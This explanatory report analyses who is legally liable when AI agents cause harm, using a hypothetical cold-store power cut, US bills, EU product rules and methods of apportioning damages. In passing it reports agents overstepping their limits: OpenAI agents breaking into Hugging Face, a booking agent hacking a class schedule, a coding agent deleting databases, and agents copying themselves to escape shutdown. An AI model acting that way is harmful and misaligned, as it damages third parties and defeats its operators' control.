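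On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. One person can use many identities to make an agent look well reviewed, or abandon an identity after causing harm. An agent that copied itself and obtained its own computing power could also keep running after its operator thought it had shut down.

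Openly downloadable models make enforcement harder. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no second set of logs, and the operator can remove any identifier that the software adds. A registry could still make unregistered agents less useful, because banks and online shops could refuse to deal with them. That would do little against an agent that breaks into a system or poses as a human customer.

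But downloadable models can make it easier to establish cause. An investigator with the same model files and settings can attempt the exact rerun that Audita needs, which an outsider can't do with a closed model on a company's servers. A deployer that uses an open model and keeps good records could therefore be easier to hold to account than one using a closed model, though cases in which the operator wants to stay hidden are still difficult.

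### US bills on registries and logs

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted agents. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers agents that consumers authorise to shop, bank or manage accounts on large online platforms. Under the draft described in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and only registered agents could use the platforms' special access. Users could revoke an agent's authority, and the agent could not pass that authority on without their specific consent.

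The bill would also require agents to keep auditable records in real time, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, it has no rule for who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. It also does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user, so an operator might use one to avoid the registry.

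The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is aimed at organisations that have agents running on their networks. It was introduced on 9 September (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking their access. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs and that NIST would have a year to produce them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

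Neither bill would guarantee the cold-store owners a usable record. Warner's bill deals with consumer agents, and the standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act would be optional for the logistics firm unless it had federal contracts. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it deals with business systems and with logs that a company can't rewrite without detection. But a standard for each company's logs would not by itself link the firm's records to the port's.

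### The cost to privacy

Good tracing records are intrusive. An agent that manages someone's email, bank account and travel will leave a log of much of that person's private life, and a log of negotiations between businesses may reveal prices and customers. Audita makes the problem worse because it assumes that all influence passes through a recorded channel, so every unrecorded conversation weakens its findings.

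Warner's draft requires agents to give users their records but lets users tell the agent to delete them. Deletion protects the user's privacy, but anyone the agent has injured may need those records to prove a claim. It might be better to keep records of consequential actions, such as payments or commands to machinery, for a fixed period and let users delete the rest. The fingerprints in a tamper-evident log help because the parties can exchange them without exchanging the messages, and disclose the contents only in a dispute.

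Tying every agent to a verified human would make it harder to create false identities, but it would also end anonymous use by people with good reasons for it. An identifier could work like a car's number plate, visible to everyone but linked to a name only in a protected register. Somebody would still have to run the register and keep it secure. The case for requiring identifiers is much stronger for agents that can spend money or shut down equipment than for agents that summarise documents.

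### Tracing the cold-store shutdown

Suppose the cold store's control system shows that the port's agent sent the final command to cut the power. The port looks responsible on that record alone. But the port's log shows that its agent was responding to revised collection times from the dispatch agent, so the investigator also needs the logistics firm's log. The firm may refuse to hand it over without a court order. If the firm has overwritten its log by then, the port has the only copy of the exchange and an obvious interest in what that copy shows.

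If both logs survive, the investigator can match the messages and put them in order, then rerun the exchange without the dispatch agent's instructions and again without the port agent's. Because neither agent's instructions would have caused the shutdown alone, the power stays on in both reruns. If one message from each agent was essential, both agents score 1 under Audita's formula. This shows that the shutdown required both agents, but not how to divide the $100m between their operators. If the agents use closed models on a developer's servers, even this finding would be only probable.

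Audita's finding of fault depends on the duties the companies set beforehand. If nobody had registered a relevant duty, Audita would report two causes but find no one at fault. If the port had required its agent to get human approval before cutting power to a store containing goods, Audita would find the port's agent at fault based on the same messages.

The agents should be easy to link to their operators in this case, since the firm and the port are known companies that deployed them openly. If the court then holds the firm alone liable, as in the original example, the owners could collect up to $50m with the records and nothing without them.

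## Finding who is liable under the law in force

Good records can show that the dispatch agent and the port's agent together stopped the refrigeration. To recover any of the $100m, the owners of the goods also need a legal ground for making someone pay. In the example so far, a court holds the logistics firm liable for the whole loss. A real court might not, and it could rule differently for different owners.

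The table lists the grounds for liability that a claimant's lawyer would check. A claimant can usually plead several in the same lawsuit. The details vary by country and, in the US, by state.

| Ground | What the owners must prove | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss | Whoever agreed to look after the goods |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage | The firm, the port, the integrator or the developer |
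| Product liability | A defect in a product, and damage caused by the defect | The integrator or the developer |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong committed by an employee in the course of the job | The firm or the port, as employer |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | An unusual activity that stays highly risky even with reasonable care | Whoever carries on the activity |
| US computer-crime law | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and a qualifying loss | Whoever gained the access |

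### Contract

An owner who hired the logistics firm to store and deliver its goods can sue on that contract. If the firm promised a result, such as keeping the goods frozen, the owner only has to show that they thawed, even if the firm was careful and nobody foresaw what the agents would do. Many storage contracts promise less. In the US, a warehouse by default owes only reasonable care, although courts commonly expect it to explain how goods that arrived in good condition spoiled.

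The contract may also limit what the owner can collect. If the firm's standard terms cap its liability to customers at $5m for any one event, those customers share $5m even if the firm and its insurer could pay $50m. Courts don't enforce every such term. In England, for instance, a business can exclude liability for negligent damage to property only as far as the exclusion is reasonable.

The firm is a customer of the integrator, whose terms may leave the firm to bear losses. If those terms cap the integrator's liability at a year's fees of, say, $200,000, the firm will recover very little from the integrator and have less money to pay the owners. The cap doesn't bind the owners, who never agreed to it. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz add that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible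 When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

### Statements made by a company's AI

Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for what their AI systems tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ruled that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers, just as it was for the rest of its website. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

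In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier treats the ruling as still open to being overturned.

Both cases concern words that a company published through an AI system. They would help an owner who left goods in the cold store because the dispatch agent said they were safe, but they don't deal with an agent that shuts down equipment without telling anyone.

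### Negligence

An owner with no contract will probably rely on negligence. Herbosch describes a general duty to take reasonable care where others are at risk of physical harm, and says that using an AI agent does not raise the standard. Spoiled goods are damaged property, so the duty usually covers their owners. A shop that never owned the goods but lost a week's sales because they didn't arrive has a weaker claim, since negligence law often doesn't compensate purely economic loss.

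To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

Suppose the port could have required a person to approve every command that cuts power to a cold store, at a cost of $50,000 a year. If a shutdown like this one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss was $100,000 a year, and the port was negligent not to require approval. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss was $10,000, and the port was not negligent. (These sums assume that approval would have prevented every such shutdown. If it would have prevented half of them, only half the expected loss counts.)

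So the case could depend on how likely two agents from different organisations are to lead each other into a shutdown, which nobody has measured. Courts also use the formula more to organise the argument than to calculate an answer. The owners' best tactic is to look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked. A software rule that blocks power cuts while there are goods in the store might cost $2,000 a year, and leaving it out would be negligent even at odds of 1 in 10,000.

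The port controlled the power, so it was better placed than the logistics firm to install such a block. To show that the firm was negligent, the owners would have to identify something it should have done, such as asking what the port's agent did with revised collection times. On these facts a court might well find the port negligent but not the firm.

The integrator and developer have somewhat different duties. Herbosch identifies two for software developers: to build reliable software and to tell users how to use it reliably. Since every AI agent can make mistakes, a careful developer should warn deployers not to rely on it uncritically, and may need to keep a human in the loop where an error could do serious harm. But the agent doesn't have to be perfect, because at some point further training costs more than it is worth. A developer isn't negligent merely because a competitor's agent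 performs better.

A negligence claim can succeed even if the defendant did not foresee the agent's act. The defendant usually must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not the exact sequence of events. It is fairly easy to foresee that an agent with control of a cold store's power might cut it at the wrong time. It is harder to foresee that a change to a lorry's collection time would have that effect, which is another reason the firm has a better defence than the port. The claim also fails if the owners can't prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss.

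Law professors quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* differ in emphasis on how hard this proof will be. Ryan Calo notes that the norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, so a claimant has little to measure a company against. Anat Lior says courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, without examining the AI's inner workings, as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. Her example works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light, but there is no equally settled rule for how a dispatch agent should answer a port's agent.

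Precedents on either point are scarce, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The intrusion at Hugging Face could have produced one. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, and a claimant could use that delay as evidence of poor monitoring. But eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said the company won't take legal action.

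### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from answering such claims by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so it would include both agents in the cold-store case.

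But the law doesn't make a defendant liable if it took reasonable care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In a California court, the logistics firm could not argue in its defense that its agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no careful firm would have expected a new collection time to stop a refrigerator, and that the port should have had a safeguard.

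Those arguments are close to the one AB 316 forbids. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but a lawyer can often rephrase that as the permitted defence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law is probably most useful against a company that offers no evidence of its own care and blames the software.

### Product liability in the United States

The firm and the port only used the agents, so a product liability claim would be against the integrator or the developer. According to Herbosch, a claimant must show that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in the unaltered agent caused damage.

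The defendant can dispute each of these elements. Courts have sometimes treated software as a service, and an agent that runs on its maker's servers for a monthly fee looks more like a service than a product. Herbosch nonetheless expects courts to classify AI agents as products. The integrator could also argue that the firm altered the agent by connecting it to new tools or writing instructions for it.

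Proving a defect would be harder still. An agent can do something unexpected without being defective, and in many US states a claimant alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. This means proving much of what a negligence claim requires. Herbosch proposes avoiding this by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the intended product for which the maker is liable however careful it was. That might not help in the cold-store case, where both agents may have worked exactly as intended until they interacted.

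American product liability also consistently excludes purely economic loss. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its databases, would face this objection if it sued a supplier for lost business.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules that date from 1985. Under the new Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, while American courts are still debating whether software is a product. Axios expects the Directive to make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable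 for defects in the software.

Under the Directive, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable even if it was not at fault. For an agent, that would normally be the integrator. The developer can be liable too if its model is a defective component. A deployer that merely uses the agent is not liable under the Directive, but one that substantially modifies it outside the manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. None of these companies can use contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person.

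A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products used with it. An agent that is safe alone could therefore be defective if it is dangerous in ordinary exchanges with other agents.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the Directive contains several presumptions in the claimant's favour:

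- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

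The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The third would be especially useful where nobody can rerun a closed model to find out exactly why it acted as it did.

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement.

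Another defence, more important for agents, protects a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. EU countries can restrict or remove this defence. Where it applies, it could defeat a claim over novel behaviour. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. After the publicity around the 2026 incidents, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known agents might leave a test environment or misuse a password.

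Even so, the Directive would do almost nothing for the cold-store owners. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to data used for professional purposes. If the whole $100m is commercial stock, none of it is recoverable. Someone who kept a private wine collection in the store could claim for the wine.

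PocketOS and Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive either, for the same reasons. Businesses can still sue under each country's ordinary law of contract and negligence, and the Directive lets countries use compensation schemes for injured people who can't recover from anyone. Of the examples so far, the Directive would most help a family whose child is injured by a household robot, if the robot was sold in the EU and the family could not prove that its makers were careless.

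### Vicarious liability

An employer cannot avoid vicarious liability by showing that it took care itself. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents like employees, as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could replace its staff with cheaper software and also escape liability for mistakes.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only when the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't breach one. O'Keefe et al. (2025) would remove this problem by imposing duties on agents directly, which they acknowledge would be a significant change to the law.

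Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American restatement of agency law, also thinks the comparison with employees is mistaken. She argues that agency in law is a consensual relationship between two persons, and software isn't a person, so an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" (summarised in Mik, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, 2026). Adrian McCullagh reaches the same view from British, Australian and American law (article presented in Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), however, suggests that courts could plausibly extend vicarious liability to AI agents that act for designers or users.

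DeMott does see a use for apparent authority, the rule that a company is bound when it leads outsiders to believe that someone may act for it. Under this rule, the port could hold the firm to the dispatch agent's messages even if it didn't know what instructions the firm had given. Mik doubts that the rule is needed if the agent is just the firm's tool. She also doubts that it would work between two AI agents, since it depends on what a person reasonably believed.

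If a court extended vicarious liability to agents anyway, it would need to limit liability for an agent's unforeseen acts, just as an employer generally isn't liable for an employee acting on business of their own. The firm probably couldn't rely on that limit, because changing collection times was the dispatch agent's job. The owners would still have to show that the agent had done something wrong. A human dispatcher could have sent the same messages without being careless, because no single message was dangerous.

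The ordinary version of the rule may help the owners more. If an employee of the port carelessly gave the port's agent permission to cut the power, the port is liable. But a company is usually not liable for an outside contractor's negligence. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta has said that its contractor Irregular misconfigured a test and accidentally gave a Meta model internet access. Someone injured in that test might have to sue Irregular, or show that Meta itself had been careless.

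In the often-cited *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated hiring decisions to Workday, which could make Workday directly liable as their agent. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the court as treating the AI system as the employer's agent, but the alleged agent was Workday, the company. The court certified a nationwide collective action in May 2025 and has not yet decided whether anyone discriminated. So far the case supports suing a supplier under discrimination law, but the cold-store owners have no comparable statute to rely on. The case also doesn't establish that software can be an agent in law.

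### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, is strictly liable for the foreseeable harm it causes. *Insuring emerging risks* describes these activities as unusual ones that create a high risk of harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under this rule, the owners would not have to point to a precaution that the firm or port had failed to take.

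They would probably fail at the first step. Scheduling lorries is common, many companies do it with software, and simple precautions such as a block on power cuts make it safe. The doctrine also covers only foreseeable harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous, so it is of limited use for unexpected harm.

Tests of an AI model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off are a better candidate for strict liability. They are unusual, and the danger is the reason for running them. Porcaro argues that the law should treat advanced AI in general as ultrahazardous. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. The American doctrine also mainly covers physical harm, so a victim like Hugging Face may not be able to use it to recover for stolen credentials and rebuilt servers.

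### US computer-crime law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue for damages. A claimant generally must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused either at least $5,000 of loss within a year or another listed kind of harm. The Act expressly excludes civil claims for negligently designed software.

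An agent's unforeseen act weakens claims that require intent more than any other kind. An engineer who tells a model to solve a hacking exercise in a sealed environment doesn't intend it to break into a real company. In a consumer case reported by Axios, an Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and asked his agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the class's booking software and took another customer off the list. His request for a place in the class doesn't prove that he intended a break-in. If he had told the agent to get past the system's security, his intent would be clear.

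A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity also raises the question of who accesses a computer when an agent does. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the user gains the access through the agent. The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

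The ruling is preliminary and concerns an agent that did what its users asked. If courts apply it to agents that break in unasked, the developer and the user could each deny liability to the victim. The developer could say that the user accessed the computer, and the user could say that they never intended the access. OpenAI would find the developer's argument harder to make about its own tests, because it was both the developer and the user.

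The Act does not help the cold-store owners, because nobody gained unauthorised access. The two agents exchanged messages through a channel that both companies had agreed to use.

### Whether the agent is a tool or a gap in the law

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Gabriel Weil (2026) warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable. He bases this warning on a comparison with employees. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, he writes, OpenAI would have been liable for the employee's wrongful conduct. The law treats the same act by an agent very differently, so Weil calls for changes to the law.

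Li takes the opposite view, that AI agents are tools whose actions are attributed to their owners, and considers this principle beyond serious dispute. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has similarly refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). The scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker discusses, would extend this approach to intent. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds, so they could do the same when a company acts through AI.

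The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because calling an agent a tool identifies a defendant without showing that the defendant did anything wrong. A driver is responsible for her car but isn't negligent if a well-maintained tyre bursts without warning. The law attributes both an employee's act and the wrong in it to the employer, whereas a tool may cause harm without anyone having done wrong. Gervais and Nay's argument would fill part of that gap if courts accepted it. But courts usually attribute intent to a company based on what some human in the company knew or wanted, and in Weil's cases no human wanted the break-in.

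Weil is right if the legal claim requires intent that nobody had, the company took every precaution a reasonable company would have taken, and no strict liability rule covers the harm. These conditions are most likely to hold when an agent causes a business to lose money or damages its data in a way the industry hasn't seen before. The tool view is right if somebody directed the harmful act, the agent broke a promise the company had made, or the company carelessly gave the agent too much power. It is also right wherever strict liability applies, as it will in the EU for many injuries to people caused by defective software.

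Much of what companies call rogue behaviour will fall on the tool side of that line, because excessive permissions and misconfigured tests are ordinary carelessness. In the cold-store case, the port's liability probably depends on whether a cheap block on power cuts was an obvious precaution. The firm may be liable only to the owners it had contracts with, up to whatever cap they accepted. If the port can also show that it took reasonable care, owners without a contract recover nothing, even though everyone knows which two agents cut the power.

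## Dividing liability when several agents contributed or the culprit is unknown

Suppose a court finds that the logistics firm and the port were both careless. It then has to decide how much each owes the owners of the goods for their $100m loss. The case is harder if the owners can show that an agent from one of several companies caused the shutdown but can't show which company's.

Krook describes what writers on business ethics call the problem of many hands, in which something bad happens at a company but so many people played a part that no individual is clearly responsible. Multi-agent systems add more contributors. An agent acts on instructions from its developer and user and on messages from other agents, and some agents can now hire people through online labour platforms. A worker whom an agent pays to switch off a cold store might not know that there is anything in it. Solozobov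 adds that when agents delegate tasks to one another, both the decisions and the evidence become scattered.

Courts have long had rules for accidents with many contributors, and those rules could apply to the operators of agents. But they mostly divide liability among parties that did something wrong. If the firm and the port both took reasonable care, and no strict liability rule applies, neither is liable.

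### Owing the whole loss or a share of it

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the whole loss. The victim can collect everything from one defendant. That defendant can then claim the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. American states combine the two rules in various ways.

Suppose the court puts 70% of the fault on the port and 30% on the firm. Under several liability, the port owes $70m and the firm owes $30m, which the firm can pay from its $50m in assets and insurance. If the port can also pay its share, the uncovered loss falls from $50m to nothing. Under joint and several liability, the owners could demand the full $100m from the port and leave it to recover $30m from the firm.

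The owners must first show that each company's carelessness helped cause the loss. This is simple if it took both agents' instructions to cut the power. If either agent alone would have cut it, each company can argue that the loss would have happened anyway. English law addresses this problem through the doctrine of "material contribution to damage". *FutureProof* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the 2026 statement of English law on AI harms, reports that the drafters see no reason why the doctrine couldn't apply to AI. Both agents would also count as causes under NESS, a more general legal test discussed in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), which defines a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

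Some losses can be divided according to what each party caused. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) contrasts asbestosis, which gets worse the more asbestos a worker inhales, with mesothelioma, a cancer whose severity doesn't depend on the amount. English courts hold each employer liable only for its part of a worker's asbestosis, even if the calculation is rough. Similarly, if several agents made unauthorised purchases from one account, a court could hold each operator liable for its own agent's purchases. The cold-store shutdown was a single event, so a court would need some other basis for dividing the $100m.

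### Measuring each agent's contribution

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that contributor's own act becomes decisive. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. Audita, the system that reruns incidents from signed records, uses a similar formula.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. The two cold-store agents each score 1, as they did under Audita's formula, and would each score 1/2 if either act alone had been enough.

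These scores need not sum to one, because each measures how close a contributor was to being decisive, not a share of a fixed total. The winning voters' scores total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. The total can also be less than one. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it just before the second arrives, the first child scores 1/2 and the second scores 0. A court that multiplied the cold-store scores by the loss would order the two companies to pay a total of $200m for $100m worth of goods.

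Shares set by the Shapley value, a method from game theory, always add up to the whole loss. Each contributor's share is the loss it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. If both agents were needed, the second to join adds the whole $100m, and if either was enough, the first does. Each agent is first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each operator owes $50m in both cases.

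With three agents, the choice of method can change what each company pays. Suppose the shutdown needed the port's agent and either one of two dispatch agents. There are six possible orders for adding the agents one at a time. The port's agent completes the combination needed for the shutdown in four of them, and each dispatch agent does so in one. The Shapley shares are therefore about $66.7m for the port's agent and $16.7m for each dispatch agent. Chockler and Halpern's scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which become $50m, $25m and $25m if the court scales them to match the loss.

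If the logistics firm ran both dispatch agents, its Shapley share would be $33.3m when the court counts agents and $50m when it counts operators. Counting operators seems better, because a company shouldn't be able to reduce its bill by running a spare agent. Neither method accounts for how careless anyone was. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so a court could use their scores only as a starting point.

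### Three rules for an unknown culprit

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California Supreme Court case, two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a companion whose position they knew. One pellet hit him in the eye. Both hunters had been negligent, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. If the victim had to prove which hunter hit him, both could escape liability. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible, and since neither could, each was liable for the whole injury. This rule, called alternative liability, works when all the possible culprits are in court and all acted wrongfully.

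The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, could not bring every possible culprit to court. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and a generation later nobody could identify the maker of her mother's pills. The court created market-share liability. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the market, each owes a portion of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the product that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. In 1985 the court held that 10% of national sales was not a substantial share.

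The English rule comes from the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Several employers had wrongfully exposed workers to asbestos dust, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Scientists couldn't establish whose dust had caused the cancer, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary rule. The court let the workers recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk. Lord Bingham limited his reasoning to cases where each employer had breached a duty to protect the worker from the dust, the worker had the disease the dust can cause, other causes could be discounted, and scientists could not identify the source.

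In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords relaxed these limits. It allowed Mr Barker's family to claim even though he had also carelessly exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. But it required each defendant to pay only in proportion to its share of the total risk. Later that year, Parliament restored liability for the whole loss, but only for mesothelioma. Under *Fairchild*, a person harmed by AI agents would therefore probably collect only a share from each operator.

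### Agents built on one shared model

Alternative liability suits agents best when there are only a few possible operators, the owners can sue all of them, and all were careless. It doesn't matter whether their agents share a model.

Market-share liability is harder to apply. All DES followed one formula, but two agents on the same model can have different tools, permissions and instructions. One may be able to cut power while the other can only send emails, so an operator's market share may be a poor estimate of the chance that its agent did the damage. If the flaw is in the model itself, plaintiffs know who made it and can sue the developer without this rule. The closest match to DES would be identical copies of a downloadable model running with standard settings, but there may be no record of how many copies exist or who runs them. The court would also have to decide whether to measure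 the market by agents, customers or messages sent.

*Fairchild* could suit a shared model better, because two copies of a model making the same mistake resemble two employers exposing a worker to the same dust. But English courts haven't extended the rule to very different possible causes. In an earlier case, a premature baby lost his sight, and only one of the five possible causes was the hospital's negligence. The House of Lords overturned a ruling in his favour because proof of the negligence was not evidence that it had blinded him. The cold-store owners would have the same difficulty if a broken thermostat or a careless technician could equally have stopped the refrigeration.

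Another difference is that the uncertainty in the asbestos cases came from the limits of science, while with agents it may come from a log that somebody deleted. According to Mills & Reeve, the English statement, which doesn't bind the courts, suggests that *Fairchild* could extend to AI where the ordinary test of causation is impractical. It also suggests that experts would be expected to rerun prompts to find out what happened.

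### Three possible operators, one of them bankrupt

Suppose the port's log shows a message from a dispatch agent but not whose agent sent it. Three logistics firms ran identical agents at the port, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the traffic. All three were careless, and one of their agents must have caused the whole $100m loss. This example ignores any claim against the port. If liability is divided by market share, the firms owe $50m, $30m and $20m. The second firm is bankrupt and pays nothing, but the other two can pay whatever they owe.

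| Rule | First firm pays | Third firm pays | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Market-share liability | $50m | $20m | $70m |
| *Fairchild*, outside mesothelioma | $50m | $20m | $70m |
| Alternative liability | $71.4m | $28.6m | $100m |
| Market shares scaled up to cover the loss | $71.4m | $28.6m | $100m |

The ordinary rule gives the owners nothing because a 50% chance is not "more likely than not". Under alternative liability, they could demand the whole $100m from either solvent firm. The table assumes that the two firms then split the bankrupt firm's share in proportion to their own shares.

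In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court of California for scaled-up shares. The court refused, and also rejected joint and several liability in market-share cases, because it wanted each company's payments to stay close to the harm its own product had caused. The choice can greatly affect how much solvent defendants owe. In one of the cases decided with *Barker*, two insolvent employers with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22% of a worker's asbestos exposure period. Shares based on that period would leave the two solvent employers together owing less than 17% of the damages.

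A bankrupt firm keeps its share of the liability because it may still be the culprit, but when a firm proves its innocence, its share is divided among the others. If the third firm proves that its agent sent nothing, the chance that the first firm is responsible becomes 62.5%, and the chance for the second becomes 37.5%. With the second firm bankrupt, the owners would receive $62.5m under market-share liability, which is less than before.

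### Charging operators that caused nothing

In this example, the third firm pays at least $20m even though there is an 80% chance that its agent had nothing to do with the shutdown. Justice Richardson made this objection in his dissent in *Sindell*, writing that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

The majority in the Supreme Court of California replied that negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost, and that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham accepted that making an employer pay without proof that it caused the harm could be unjust, but thought this "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

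The averaging argument is strong for DES because the drug harmed so many people. A $100m shutdown might happen only once, leaving no later cases to even out the mistake. A defender can still say the rule charges each firm for the risk it created. Chockler and Halpern measure blame this way. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. Only one marksman caused the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew. A court that averages over its own uncertainty about the three logistics firms gets 50%, 30% and 20%.

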